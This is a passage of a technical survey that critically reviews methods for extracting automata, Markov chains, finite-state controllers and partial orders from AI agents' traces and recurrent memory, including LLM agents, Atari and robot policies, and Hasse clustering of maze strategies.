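Across all twelve datasets, RPNI produced 15 to 3,036 times as many states, but the comparison is weak. RPNI had no negative examples and hit a 120-second time limit on most datasets, so its automata are largely unmerged prefix trees. A lack of negative examples normally makes the standard algorithm merge too much, as happened with EDSM, which collapsed to a single state in every test. Cho and colleagues' implementation of RPNI, however, kept nearly all the states. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the size of the prefix trees.

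Alergia is a fairer comparison because it needs no negative examples. It matched the fitness of the smaller automata with 1.0 to 6.0 times as many states. Cho and colleagues treat the extra states as a drawback, but some may be useful. Their own automata are small because the alphabets are small, regardless of what the agents do. Alergia adds a state when the same event leads to measurably different behaviour after different histories, and a developer might well want to know about that difference.

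### Predicting the next event

Cho and colleagues also used their automata to predict what an agent does next. They measured the error in bits by averaging −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the event that came next. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On five datasets, the error was 2.44 bits when guessing from the overall frequency of each event and 0.93 bits with the automaton. RPNI did worse than the overall frequencies, at 3.40 bits, because most of its states had too few events to estimate probabilities from.

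The automaton's predictions are almost identical to those of a model that counts adjacent pairs of events, because each of the automaton's states records only the last event. The two differ by at most 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. The automaton is in effect a larger version of the maze's five-node policy graph, so good next-step predictions don't show that it has found any structure beyond which events tend to follow which.

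The automaton misses some of the structure in the traces. A standard statistical model that used up to seven earlier events had an error of 0.75 bits, about a fifth less than the automaton's. Adding the automaton's state to that model reduced the error only to 0.73 bits. In another comparison, which estimated probabilities differently, adding the state reduced the error by more, 0.155 bits on average. But the state contains no information beyond what is in the recent events, so this gain must come from better probability estimates.

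The automata were more useful as hints to a language model. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to predict an agent's next action, with help either from the automaton or from Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts typical sequences of steps from successful runs. The automaton gave better predictions than Agent Workflow Memory on all eight datasets, by between 0.8 and 25.3 percentage points. The format mattered a great deal. On a retail help desk dataset, the model was right 27.6% of the time with no hints, 52.9% with Agent Workflow Memory, 52.2% with a full description of the automaton, and 65.1% with a short list of likely next steps and continuations. Cho and colleagues chose the format on this dataset, so the last figure may be slightly inflated, but the short format also did best on the other seven. A person might also have trouble using a full diagram with 43 states.

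### Markov chains from twenty runs

ATLAS, the system by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, uses Alergia to learn a *Markov chain* (an automaton with a probability on each arrow) from the 20 runs on each task. Each state is labelled with an action and the observation that followed. Two states can share a label if the agent behaves differently after them, so the chain can in principle capture information that the labels don't show, such as whether the agent has already tried an approach that failed.

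Twenty runs provide little data for this. They all pass through the root of the prefix tree but soon spread out, so most later nodes have only a few visits. At ε = 0.05, the default in the software library that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used, the test can rarely separate such nodes if their labels match. Most of the distinctions in the chains therefore probably come from the labels, which a language model wrote, and only a few from differences in later behaviour.

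The chains can also be too large to read. One had 57 states, and keeping only the shortest paths to success and removing loops cut it to seven. For another chain, with 41 states, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues kept the most probable arrows, dropped states that couldn't lead to success, and merged groups of states that the agent could move between in both directions. This also left seven states, but one of the merged groups hid a step that was important for success.

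To test whether the chains contain usable knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave them to two much smaller language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model made five attempts at each task, 60 in all, with each kind of help:

| Help from the chain | Success, 8 billion | Success, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Most common steps to success | 1.7% | 11.7% |
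| Short summary by a large model | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Longer guide by a large model | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| One suggestion at a time | 28.3% | 38.3% |

In the last mode, a program follows the chain while the small model works. After each step, it finds the matching state and suggests one next action. For the smaller model, only this mode clearly helped. The change from 5.0% to 8.3% is from three successes to five, which could easily be chance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small models lose track of which step they are on in a longer plan, and the chain keeps track for them.

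The chain may not account for all of the improvement from 5.0% to 28.3%. The step-by-step mode also stops the model from repeating itself and detects dead ends, and the system stores the original commands behind each abstract action. No experiment kept these aids and replaced the chain with a simpler source of suggestions, such as counts of adjacent action pairs. Each chain also came from a larger model's runs on the same task that the small model then attempted, so the test shows that a chain can pass on what one model did to another model facing the same task, but it provides little evidence about new tasks.

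### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

All of these agents were language models with named tools or written records, and Cho and colleagues warn that their automata would no longer be compact for agents with many more possible actions. The closest test on reinforcement-learning agents is in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026). They trained neural networks with memory on tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, such as navigating a maze or steering a drone. They then ran Alergia on the recorded observations and actions, using a chi-squared test instead of the Hoeffding bound.

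The result is a *finite-state controller*, an automaton that reads an observation, picks an action and moves to its next memory node. It can play the game itself, and because the rules of each task were known, a program could calculate its expected score exactly. Averages over ten training runs look like this, with higher scores better:

| Task | Possible observations | Network's score | Controller's score | Memory nodes |
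|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 20 |
| Rocks | about 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 | 6 |
| Drone | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5 |
| Evade | about 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 4 |

Controllers with only a handful of memory nodes played nearly as well as the network, which suggests that the agents made little use of the past. But a controller with four nodes isn't necessarily easy to read. It chooses its action from the node and the observation together, so although its memory is small, its full table in the Evade task could have over 600,000 entries. A similar score also doesn't prove that the controller makes the same moves as the network.

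Hudák and colleagues found Alergia less reliable when one policy had to work across hundreds or thousands of versions of a task. In a task with moving obstacles, its controllers averaged −159 in the worst version, compared with −87 for controllers from another method, which trains a second neural network to imitate the first. They also note that automata learning generally works less well when there are many possible observations and actions.

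Learning an automaton from continuous observations first requires a finite alphabet, which Muškardin's method CASTLE builds by clustering. In Mountain Car, it sorted the car's positions and speeds into 16 groups. An extension of Alergia that distinguishes actions from observations then learned automata of 28 to 52 states. There are more states than groups because the same group can lead to different results depending on how the car got there. The automata describe how the car responds to each action, not which action the agent chooses. Muškardin used such models to compute new policies, and to steer trained agents into chosen situations and compare how they performed.

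### Automata of the task and automata of the agent

Much of the work that learns automata from reinforcement-learning traces is meant to find the structure of a task so that an agent can learn it faster, rather than to describe the agent. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore while a second program builds an automaton of subgoals. The automaton must end in an accepting state on traces that reach the goal and in a rejecting state on traces that fail. When the agent produces a trace that the automaton misclassifies, the program builds a new one, always with as few states as possible. Agents guided by these automata eventually did about as well as agents guided by handmade ones. Failed episodes work as negative examples here because the automaton describes what completes the task.

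Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had only positive traces and no way to answer L*'s queries. Their program searches for the smallest automaton that fits the traces. Because a one-state automaton that accepts everything would always fit, the program also checks every sequence of a chosen length l that the automaton allows, and forbids those that never appear in the traces. A larger l gives a closer fit. With the resulting automata, agents needed about a hundredth of the training steps that ordinary methods took, and they made progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards.

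L* is also more practical for learning automata that describe tasks than automata that describe agents. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020), the agent answers membership queries by trying the queried sequences during exploration, and the resulting automaton describes when the task gives a reward. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) also uses L* to learn when rewards occur, and notes that a true equivalence query is usually impossible in practice.

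An automaton that describes a task can look identical to one that describes an agent's behaviour. The seven-state automaton that k-Tails finds in the maze correctly describes how to win, and the traces of any set of players who between them used all three routes would produce it. If an agent always fetched the explosive and then the key, its automaton would be a single line, XKRD, even though the task allows two other orders. If an agent used all three orders but strongly preferred one, the preference would appear only in the probabilities on the arrows.

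One way to separate the task's structure from the agent's is to collect traces from a different agent on the same task. Whatever stays the same probably belongs to the task. By this standard, many of the arrows that Cho and colleagues found belong to the tools and tasks, since a single automaton could replay the traces of four different language models. Lo and Jafari collected their maze traces while the agent was still learning, so the traces come from many successive policies. An automaton fitted to them would describe ways of winning the maze better than it would describe the final agent.

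## Extracting automata from a policy's internal memory

An automaton learned from traces can keep track of things that the agent doesn't. Suppose a maze agent always fetches the explosive, blows up the rock, fetches the key and opens the door. It may remember what it has picked up, or it may just look at an inventory on the screen. Either way, it leaves the trace XRKD. Someone who has the agent's network as well as its records can instead build the automaton from what the network stores from one step to the next.

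### The hidden state

A *recurrent* policy is a neural network with a memory. At step t it holds a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, h_t, and computes a second list, the features f_t, from the current observation. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, describe its operation with two rules:

a_t = π(h_t)

h_{t+1} = δ(f_t, h_t)

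The first rule chooses the action and the second updates the memory. Anything the network remembers about the past has to be in h_t.

A recurrent network is already close to an automaton, since a fixed rule takes it from one hidden state to the next. But hidden states are continuous, so exactly the same one rarely occurs twice. Sorting them into finitely many groups gives a finite automaton without anyone having to define an event alphabet first. This may also take less data. Alergia needs many examples of what follows each of two histories to tell them apart, whereas a researcher can compare two hidden states after a single visit to each. However, different hidden states can lead to the same behaviour, so the first grouping usually has far more states than it needs.

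### Moore machine networks

A *Moore machine* is an automaton with an output attached to each state, which here is the agent's action. Koul and colleagues convert a trained recurrent policy into one in six steps:

1. **Record.** They run the policy and save its features and hidden states. For video games they mix in random actions, so that the records cover more situations.
2. **Compress.** They train two autoencoders, one for features and one for hidden states. Each squeezes its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Every unit of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
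3. **Insert.** They place the autoencoders inside the original network, so that all features and memories pass through the codes.
4. **Fine-tune.** Imperfect rebuilding can change the agent's behaviour, so they train the altered network to match the action probabilities of the original.
5. **Tabulate.** They run the altered network and list the codes that occur. Each memory code becomes a state and each feature code becomes an observation symbol. A table records which state follows each recorded pair of state and symbol.
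6. **Minimise.** A standard algorithm merges states that it can treat as equivalent, and then symbols that have the same effects.

An ordinary tanh unit seldom settles near 0, so step 2 uses φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at x = 0 is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so values can collect around 0 as well as around −1 and 1.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks with known answers. In one task the agent could act on the current observation alone, in another the observations were useless and it had to count steps, and a third required both observing and counting. The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. It also recovered the known machines for six of seven simple grammars when the memory code had 16 units. With 8 units, the extracted machine for a grammar that needs four states had 115, so small reconstruction errors can create many spurious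 states.

They then applied it to six Atari games. The networks were small, with a hidden state of 32 numbers. These are the results for one choice of code sizes:

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
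| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

In four games the codes preserved the score. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the altered network never did. That moment is rare in the records, so the autoencoders reconstructed it poorly. The eight-state machine therefore describes an agent that gets stuck after the first board, unlike the original.

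With other code sizes, the Pong automaton shrank to three states, one per action. The next state depended only on the current observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy used no memory. The Bowling and Freeway automata each had a single observation symbol, so those policies ignored the screen. The Freeway agent moved up at every step. The Bowling agent played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop of actions, a pattern the researchers say is hard to notice by watching the agent play.

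### What minimisation hid

Two years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) reported in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that they could learn little else from the minimised machines. A single state often covered moments with nothing in common. In Ms Pac-Man, one state covered the start of the game, a narrow escape from a ghost and the nearly empty board at the end. Minimisation preserves the machine's behaviour without regard to whether a person could name what each state means.

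The transition table being minimised is probably also too empty to show what the network remembers. One Pong machine had 383 states and 369 symbols, or over 140,000 cells, but each state led to only one next state. The algorithm can fill an empty cell with any state, so it can merge two states unless a recorded observation separates them. If nearly every screen occurs at only one point in the game, a rule that maps screens directly to actions will fit the records whether or not the network uses its memory. The three states of the minimised Pong machine are therefore weak evidence that the policy used no memory.

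Danesh and colleagues kept the full machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each unbranched run of states with one arrow, unrolled loops that involved no decision, combined parallel arrows, and removed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. This left the *decision points*, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

In a Pong machine with 384 states, these reductions left one decision point, which the agent reached once per round. To find what determined the choice, the researchers took two screens that led to different branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the two screens' codes. The important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. Someone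 who saw only the important pixels could wrongly conclude that the agent watches the ball to plan its shot.

To test whether such choices mattered, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the rarest, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. They restored a branch only if the score fell by more than a set amount.

| Environment | States in full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning | Decision points in minimised machine |
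|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 19 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 | 5 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 404, 404 | 8 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060, 3,060 | 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180, 172 | 41 |

In all seven Atari games tested, including Pong and Seaquest, no decision points remained, so the machines could play just as well from a fixed list of actions, without input from the screen. For Pong, this nearly reverses the earlier conclusion that the policy reacted to the screen and needed no memory. Minimisation could also mislead. In Boxing, the full machine had no decision points, but the minimised one had 19. Koul and colleagues had concluded from their own minimised Boxing machine that the policy used both memory and observations.

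The games were deterministic, so a list of actions that won once would win every time. Pruning shows that the score didn't depend on looking at the screen, but most of the full machines did branch on what was there. Because removing those branches can change the agent's behaviour, a pruned machine is useful for finding which decisions matter to the score, but not for describing what the agent does.

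R2D2, a newer training algorithm, produced much stronger players of some games, scoring over 50,000 points in Space Invaders. Pruning also reduced these players' machines to fixed lists. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the method often produced no machine they could analyse. They couldn't tell whether the codes were at fault or the networks had memorised many separate routines.

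CartPole, which starts differently each time, gave the most readable result. The pruned machine mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right. It switches from left to right when the falling pole's speed crosses a threshold, and switches back based on both the pole's speed and angle.

### Querying the network

Access to the network also makes the queries of L* easier to answer, because an experimenter can feed in any sequence directly instead of staging it in a game. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. They answer a membership query by running the network on the string, and they use its hidden states to look for counterexamples.

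They divide the space of hidden states into regions, beginning with a single region, and treat the regions as the states of a second, rougher automaton. A program explores this automaton and the one proposed by L* side by side. Suppose the network judges whether a maze trace is a win, and one region contains the hidden states after both K and XRK. The L* automaton keeps the two apart, because D should complete a win only after XRK. The program therefore runs KD and XRKD through the network:

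- If the network accepts XRKD and rejects KD, the region is too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two.
- If the network accepts both, the L* automaton is wrong about KD, which becomes a counterexample.

Every counterexample is a string on which an automaton and the network give different outputs, and the program splits a region only when the network's outputs require it. But even if the two automata match, the network may still differ from both on a string that nobody has tried.

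Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven simple grammars in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random languages that need 10 states, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on about 99.9% of strings 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which cuts every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, often produced over 60,000 states for the same networks and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

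The counterexamples also exposed faults in the networks. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the method couldn't summarise this network, and after three minutes it proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Because L* has to account for every irregularity, a network that has learned a messy rule gives a huge automaton or none at all.

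These networks give yes-or-no answers, but a policy chooses among actions. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the approach to machines with an output at every state, and to transformers. Applying it to a game would still require a finite set of observation symbols, and many of the sequences that L* tests could never occur in play.

### How much a finite memory loses

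Hudák and colleagues, who ran Alergia on policies with memory, also built an imitation network that improves on the three-valued codes. A code with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, which makes the number of states hard to control. Their network instead chooses among a fixed number of memory nodes, and the choice can be random. With three nodes, it did as well in the maze task as Alergia's controller did with 20. Because the imitation network learns from the policy's observations and actions, its nodes needn't correspond to anything in the policy's own memory.

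In a harder task, where one policy had to handle thousands of versions of an environment, the finite controllers fell further behind the original policy as that policy improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitation network keep a continuous memory, it performed as well as the original, so the discrete memory was responsible for the loss. A small automaton may work well for a mediocre agent but leave out more of the agent's behaviour as the agent improves.

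Extraction can be exact when the correct behaviour is a finite procedure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks on traces of handwritten programs that do arithmetic on a grid, without showing them the programs' internal states. For binary addition, they used 25 traces with numbers of up to three digits, and the networks then added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. In one version, the network's memory update consists of probabilities of moving between states, and keeping only the most probable move gives an automaton. They proved that the automata extracted from their networks follow the original programs on inputs of any length. The proofs extend to the networks only under the assumption that the networks' calculations remain stable, which experiments support, so an automaton that follows the program exactly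 may not describe its network exactly.

### Building a robot policy around an automaton

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, the robotics paper whose machine has states such as reach and grasp, adapts L* to recordings of robot arms. Nobody can query a recording, so the program looks for answers in the data:

1. An encoder turns each camera image and arm position into a list of numbers, and a relative of DBSCAN clusters these into symbols.
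2. A small recurrent network summarises the symbols and actions so far. Its training pulls successive summaries together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes.
3. The program takes a known summary, finds every moment in the data with a similar history, and looks at what came next. If the next summary is unlike all the known ones, it becomes a new state.
4. The program then checks whether the machine can reproduce test trajectories, with roughly the right actions. If it can't, the program adds the histories leading up to the failure and repeats the search.

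Each transition in the automaton stores the average of the actions recorded for it. This average is too imprecise to control a robot arm, so another network corrects it at every step.

The machine and the correcting network together form a new policy. The recordings can come from human demonstrations or from an existing policy. If they come from an existing policy, the method reuses that policy's encoder, but it still takes its summaries of the past from the newly trained recurrent network rather than from that policy's memory.

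| Task | Compared with | Its success rate | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking two cubes (simulated) | GMM, an imitation-learning policy | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | GMM | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Stacking Lego (real) | π0.5, a large vision-language-action model | 58.8% | 88.2% |
| Sorting cans (real) | π0.5 | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Moving a clothes hanger (real) | π0.5 | 64.7% | 94.1% |
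| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | FLOWER, another such model | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Five steps that depend on each other (simulated) | FLOWER | 15.9% | 28.2% |

The new policy achieved these results with 23 million parameters, compared with 3.4 billion for π0.5. The percentages for the real robot are consistent with 17 attempts per task, so the exact margins are uncertain. These are good results for control, but they don't show that the machine explains an existing policy. In the FLOWER comparisons, the machine came from FLOWER's internal representations, but the new policy completed the harder sequence nearly twice as often as FLOWER, so it can't be behaving as FLOWER does.

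The machine also depends on the encoder. Three encoders gave three different machines for the peg task, and the researchers treat the structure that gives the best control as the best one. This standard makes sense for building a robot, but a developer who wants to know what an existing robot is doing would need another way to choose among the three. For their structural analysis, the researchers clustered the data again with k-means to remove noise, so the published diagrams may not match the machines that controlled the robots.

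### Phases inside the network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that the phases people see in behaviour can correspond to something in a network. They trained models to predict the next action of expert agents from everything the agents had seen and done so far. The agents, which either moved through a grid world or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, visited coloured locations in a set order. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for the current target.

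In the grid world, a linear classifier could predict the agent's current target from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To test whether this information affects behaviour, the researchers trained a matrix U for each target and used it to change one layer's activations from e to e + Ue. Applying the matrices in the right order made the models visit targets in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training. This worked best near the middle layers.

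They then trained a second network, without labels, to decide which change to apply and when to switch. It blends the previous instruction z_{t−1} with a new proposal z̃_t:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

The old instruction continues when β_t is near 0 and is replaced by the new one when β_t is near 1. Training did not directly penalise frequent switching, yet β_t stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped when the agent turned to a new target. In the robot task, the resulting division into phases was almost perfect.

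This makes it more plausible that phases read from behaviour are real features of an agent and not just a convenience for the reader. The case is still a favourable one, because the researchers built the tasks out of separate targets and the models learned to imitate agents that pursued them one by one. An agent that learned from rewards in a less orderly task might have no such internal phases, even if an observer could divide its episodes neatly.

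The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with phases found from behaviour alone. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together from the start, instead of training the predictor first and then freezing it, most settings produced a single switch at the beginning of the episode. The networks still learned to predict actions from records of behaviour, but they no longer divided the episode into phases. Accurate action predictions therefore don't confirm that a method has put the phase boundaries in the right places.

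An agent's first few steps are also hard to label because they are often consistent with several targets. For this reason, the linear classifier's confidence in the target increased as the walk went on. The network that found the switches avoided this problem during training because it took the whole episode as input. A monitor watching a live agent would have to label the first steps without access to the later ones.

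## Generalising traces by the order of events

An automaton describes behaviour one step at a time, by giving the events that can follow each history. Another kind of description keeps only the orderings of events that all traces in a set share. In every winning trace of the maze, the agent blows up the rock before opening the door, so the description keeps that order. The agent fetches the key before the explosive in some winning traces and after it in others, so the description leaves the order of those two events open.

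### What the winning traces share

The four events make six pairs. This table gives the event that comes first in each pair:

| Pair | KXRD | XKRD | XRKD | Same in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key, explosive | K | X | X | no |
| key, rock | K | K | R | no |
| key, door | K | K | K | yes |
| explosive, rock | X | X | X | yes |
| explosive, door | X | X | X | yes |
| rock, door | R | R | R | yes |

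The last four rows form a *partial order*, a set of "this comes before that" constraints that may leave some pairs unordered. The constraints have to be transitive, so if X comes before R and R before D, then X also comes before D. They can't run in a circle either, since that would put an event before itself. "X before D" follows from two other constraints, so a drawing can omit it. A *Hasse diagram* omits every arrow that other arrows imply, which leaves three in the maze:

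X → R → D ← K

The player fetches the explosive, blows up the rock and opens the door, and fetches the key at any time before opening the door.

Three complete orders of the four events satisfy these constraints. D has to come last, because each of the other events comes before it. K, X and R have six possible orders, and X comes before R in three of them: KXR, XKR and XRK. Adding D to the end of each gives the three winning traces, so the diagram excludes the other 21 orders.

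A *linear extension* of a partial order is a complete order that satisfies it. For example, four items with two constraints, 1 before 2 and 3 before 4, have six linear extensions (Mesinga Mwafise, 2026, *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets*).

Shared order can also predict traces that nobody has recorded. Comparing only KXRD and XRKD gives the same four constraints, so someone who had seen just those two wins would correctly expect XKRD to be possible. But the generalisation can go too far. If an agent always performs three actions in the order ABC or CBA, no pair has a fixed order, so the partial order is empty and allows all six orders, even though B always comes second.

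k-Tails found the smallest automaton that accepts exactly the three wins. It has seven states (not counting a state for rejected sequences) and eight arrows. Its states are the possible sets of completed events: nothing, K, X, KX, XR, KXR and KXRD. No two can merge, because each needs different events to complete a win. The difference in size between the automaton and the partial order grows quickly when more events are unordered. If ten events could happen in any order, the partial order would have no arrows, but the automaton would need 1,024 states and a list of the traces would have 3,628,800 lines.

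### Choosing among partial orders that fit

Of the 219 partial orders on four events, 14 hold in all three winning traces. One of them has all four constraints that the traces share. Each of the other 13 omits at least one of these constraints, and the empty partial order omits all four. The partial order with all four constraints is therefore the most specific description that fits the traces, and it implies the others.

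Lo and Jafari (2026) prove in *Wiring diagram extraction and gluing* that any set of traces without repeated events has exactly one most specific partial order that fits them all. A program can find it by checking each pair of events, as in the table above.

The problem is harder when the traces contain several strategies, as in the version of the maze with a coin. There, the winning traces all share only one constraint, that the explosive comes before the rock, which is too general to explain either way of winning. A program therefore has to group the traces by strategy as well as find what the traces in each group share.

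### Hasse clustering

Lo and Jafari published an algorithm for this in November 2025 and called it *Hasse clustering*. The user supplies the traces, a short list of events, a coverage threshold t and a maximum number of strategies r. The program then does the following:

1. **Build the matrices.** It turns each trace into a *precedence matrix*, with a row and a column for each event. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if both events occur and every occurrence of i comes before every occurrence of j. Otherwise it is 0.
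2. **Test every partial order.** It generates all the partial orders on the listed events and finds the traces that satisfy each one. A trace satisfies a partial order if its matrix has a 1 for every constraint.
3. **Combine them.** It finds every set of at most r partial orders that covers at least t% of the traces, meaning that each covered trace satisfies at least one member of the set.
4. **Keep the most specific sets.** It discards a set if a different qualifying set is more specific. This means that every partial order in the second set either also belongs to the first or adds constraints to one that does.

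For the original maze, the matrix of the final partial order is

| | K | X | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **X** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm relies only on whether one set of constraints contains another. Unlike k-means or DBSCAN, it needs no measure of distance between traces, so nobody has to decide whether XKRD is closer to KXRD or to XRKD.

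The user still has to choose r, and this choice matters more than the word "maximum" suggests. Step 4 rewards specific descriptions, and a larger set of partial orders can usually be more specific. Following the four steps on the maze's three wins with t = 100 gives these results:

- With r = 1, the output is X → R → D ← K.
- With r = 2, there are two rival answers. One has KXRD as a strategy of its own and, as the other strategy, X first, then K and R in either order, then D. The other answer has XRKD as a strategy of its own and, as the other, K and X in either order, then R, then D.
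- With r = 3, each trace becomes its own strategy, so the algorithm simply returns the data.

In this example, r works much like k in k-means. Lo and Jafari used r = 1 for a game they had designed with one winning strategy and r = 2 for a game with two. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know how many winning strategies there were.

### Results on the two games

Lo and Jafari trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They took the 80 wins from the first game's 284 episodes and ran Hasse clustering on the events K, X, R and D, with t = 100 and r = 1. It returned the partial order in the matrix above. With these settings, checking the six pairs of events would have given the same answer without a search.

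The second game is a better test. It adds a coin (C) behind a second rock, and collecting the coin wins the game. The agent won 125 of 310 episodes, 74 by opening the door and 51 by collecting the coin. The wins took seven forms:

- **Door:** KXRD, XKRD, XRKD
- **Coin:** XRC, KXRC, XKRC, XRKC

In the last three coin traces, the player picks up the key without ever needing it. With t = 100 and r = 2, the algorithm returned one set of two partial orders:

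- X → R → C
- X → R → D ← K

These are the two winning strategies. The first omits the unnecessary key because a constraint such as "K before C" would exclude XRC, in which the player never collects the key. Without K, one description covers all four coin traces.

The wins in both games come from the whole training run, which probably helped. A fully trained agent might have won with the same order of events every time. The algorithm would then have returned that complete order, which would reflect the agent's habit as well as the rules of the game.

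### The comparison with ordinary clustering

Lo and Jafari also sorted the 125 wins with DBSCAN and with agglomerative clustering. They measured the distance between two wins by counting the entries in which their precedence matrices differ:

| Traces | Differing entries |
|---|---|
| KXRC and XKRC | 2 |
| XRC and any coin win with the key | 3 |
| KXRC and KXRD | 6 |
| XRC and any door win | 7 |

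Coin wins are close to other coin wins and far from door wins. DBSCAN therefore formed two clusters at a radius of 3, 4 or 5, with all 74 door wins in one and all 51 coin wins in the other. Agglomerative clustering made the same division at distance thresholds from 3 to 7.

To turn each cluster into a partial order, the researchers used a second procedure, which computes a "common matrix". For the door cluster it gave the correct strategy. For the coin cluster it gave

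X → R → C ← K

Anyone following this diagram would fetch a key they didn't need. Lo and Jafari point out that the steps are sufficient for winning but not necessary, and conclude that Hasse clustering is more effective.

However, the definitions show that the mistake comes from the summary, not the clustering. The common matrix has a 1 for "i before j" if i comes before j in at least one episode and in every episode where both occur. The cluster sizes at a smaller DBSCAN radius imply that the player collected the key in 11 of the 51 coin wins. The key came first in all 11, because collecting the coin ends the episode. The other 40 wins had no effect because they didn't include the key, so "K before C" got a 1.

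Hasse clustering treats a missing event differently. The matrix for XRC has a 0 for "K before C", so the trace doesn't satisfy that constraint. The same rule would have corrected the other methods' summaries. Suppose an entry in the summary is 1 only if it is 1 in every matrix in the cluster:

| Cluster | Constraints present in every matrix | Hasse diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 51 coin wins | X before R, X before C, R before C | X → R → C |
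| 74 door wins | X before R, X before D, R before D, K before D | X → R → D ← K |

This plain intersection gives exactly the output of Hasse clustering, as explained by a theorem in the 2026 paper by Lo and Jafari. The theorem applies when t = 100, no trace repeats an event, and each trace satisfies exactly one of the partial orders in an output set. Each of those partial orders is then the plain intersection of its own group.

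The clean comparison is therefore evidence for one way of summarising a cluster over another, and doesn't show that Hasse clustering forms better groups. The common matrix records which of two events comes first when both happen, but describing a strategy requires knowing which events both happen, in that order, every time.

Ordinary clustering even had a small advantage, because it produced two clusters over a fairly wide range of settings, whereas Hasse clustering was given the number of clusters as an input. The researchers also repeated the comparison with corrupted traces, which are harder to group.

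### The cost of the search

Testing every partial order soon becomes impractical. OEIS's *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the counts in the second column. The third column is the number of possible pairs, which matters when r = 2:

| Events | Partial orders | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 219 | 23,871 |
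| 5 | 4,231 | about 8.9 million |
| 6 | 130,023 | about 8.5 billion |
| 8 | 431,723,379 | about 93 quadrillion |

Step 4 then has to compare the qualifying sets with one another. The jump from five events to six explains why Lo and Jafari were limited to five on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The 2026 version of the algorithm generates only partial orders that fit at least one recorded trace. A trace of four different events fits 40 of the 219 partial orders on those events, so this saves a good deal of memory. In the next test, Lo and Jafari sorted 240 videos of figure skaters into six types of jump, using eight events such as approaching backwards or tapping the ice with the toe. The algorithm still needed too much memory to run with r = 6 on their computer.

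They ran it twice instead. The first run used six of the events, with r = 5 and t = 95, and sorted 239 videos into five clusters. The flip and lutz jumps shared a cluster of 76 videos because they differ only in which edge of the blade the skater uses. The second run added the edge and split this cluster into 38 flips and 38 lutzes without a mistake. In each of the other four clusters, between 95% and 100% of the videos showed the right jump.

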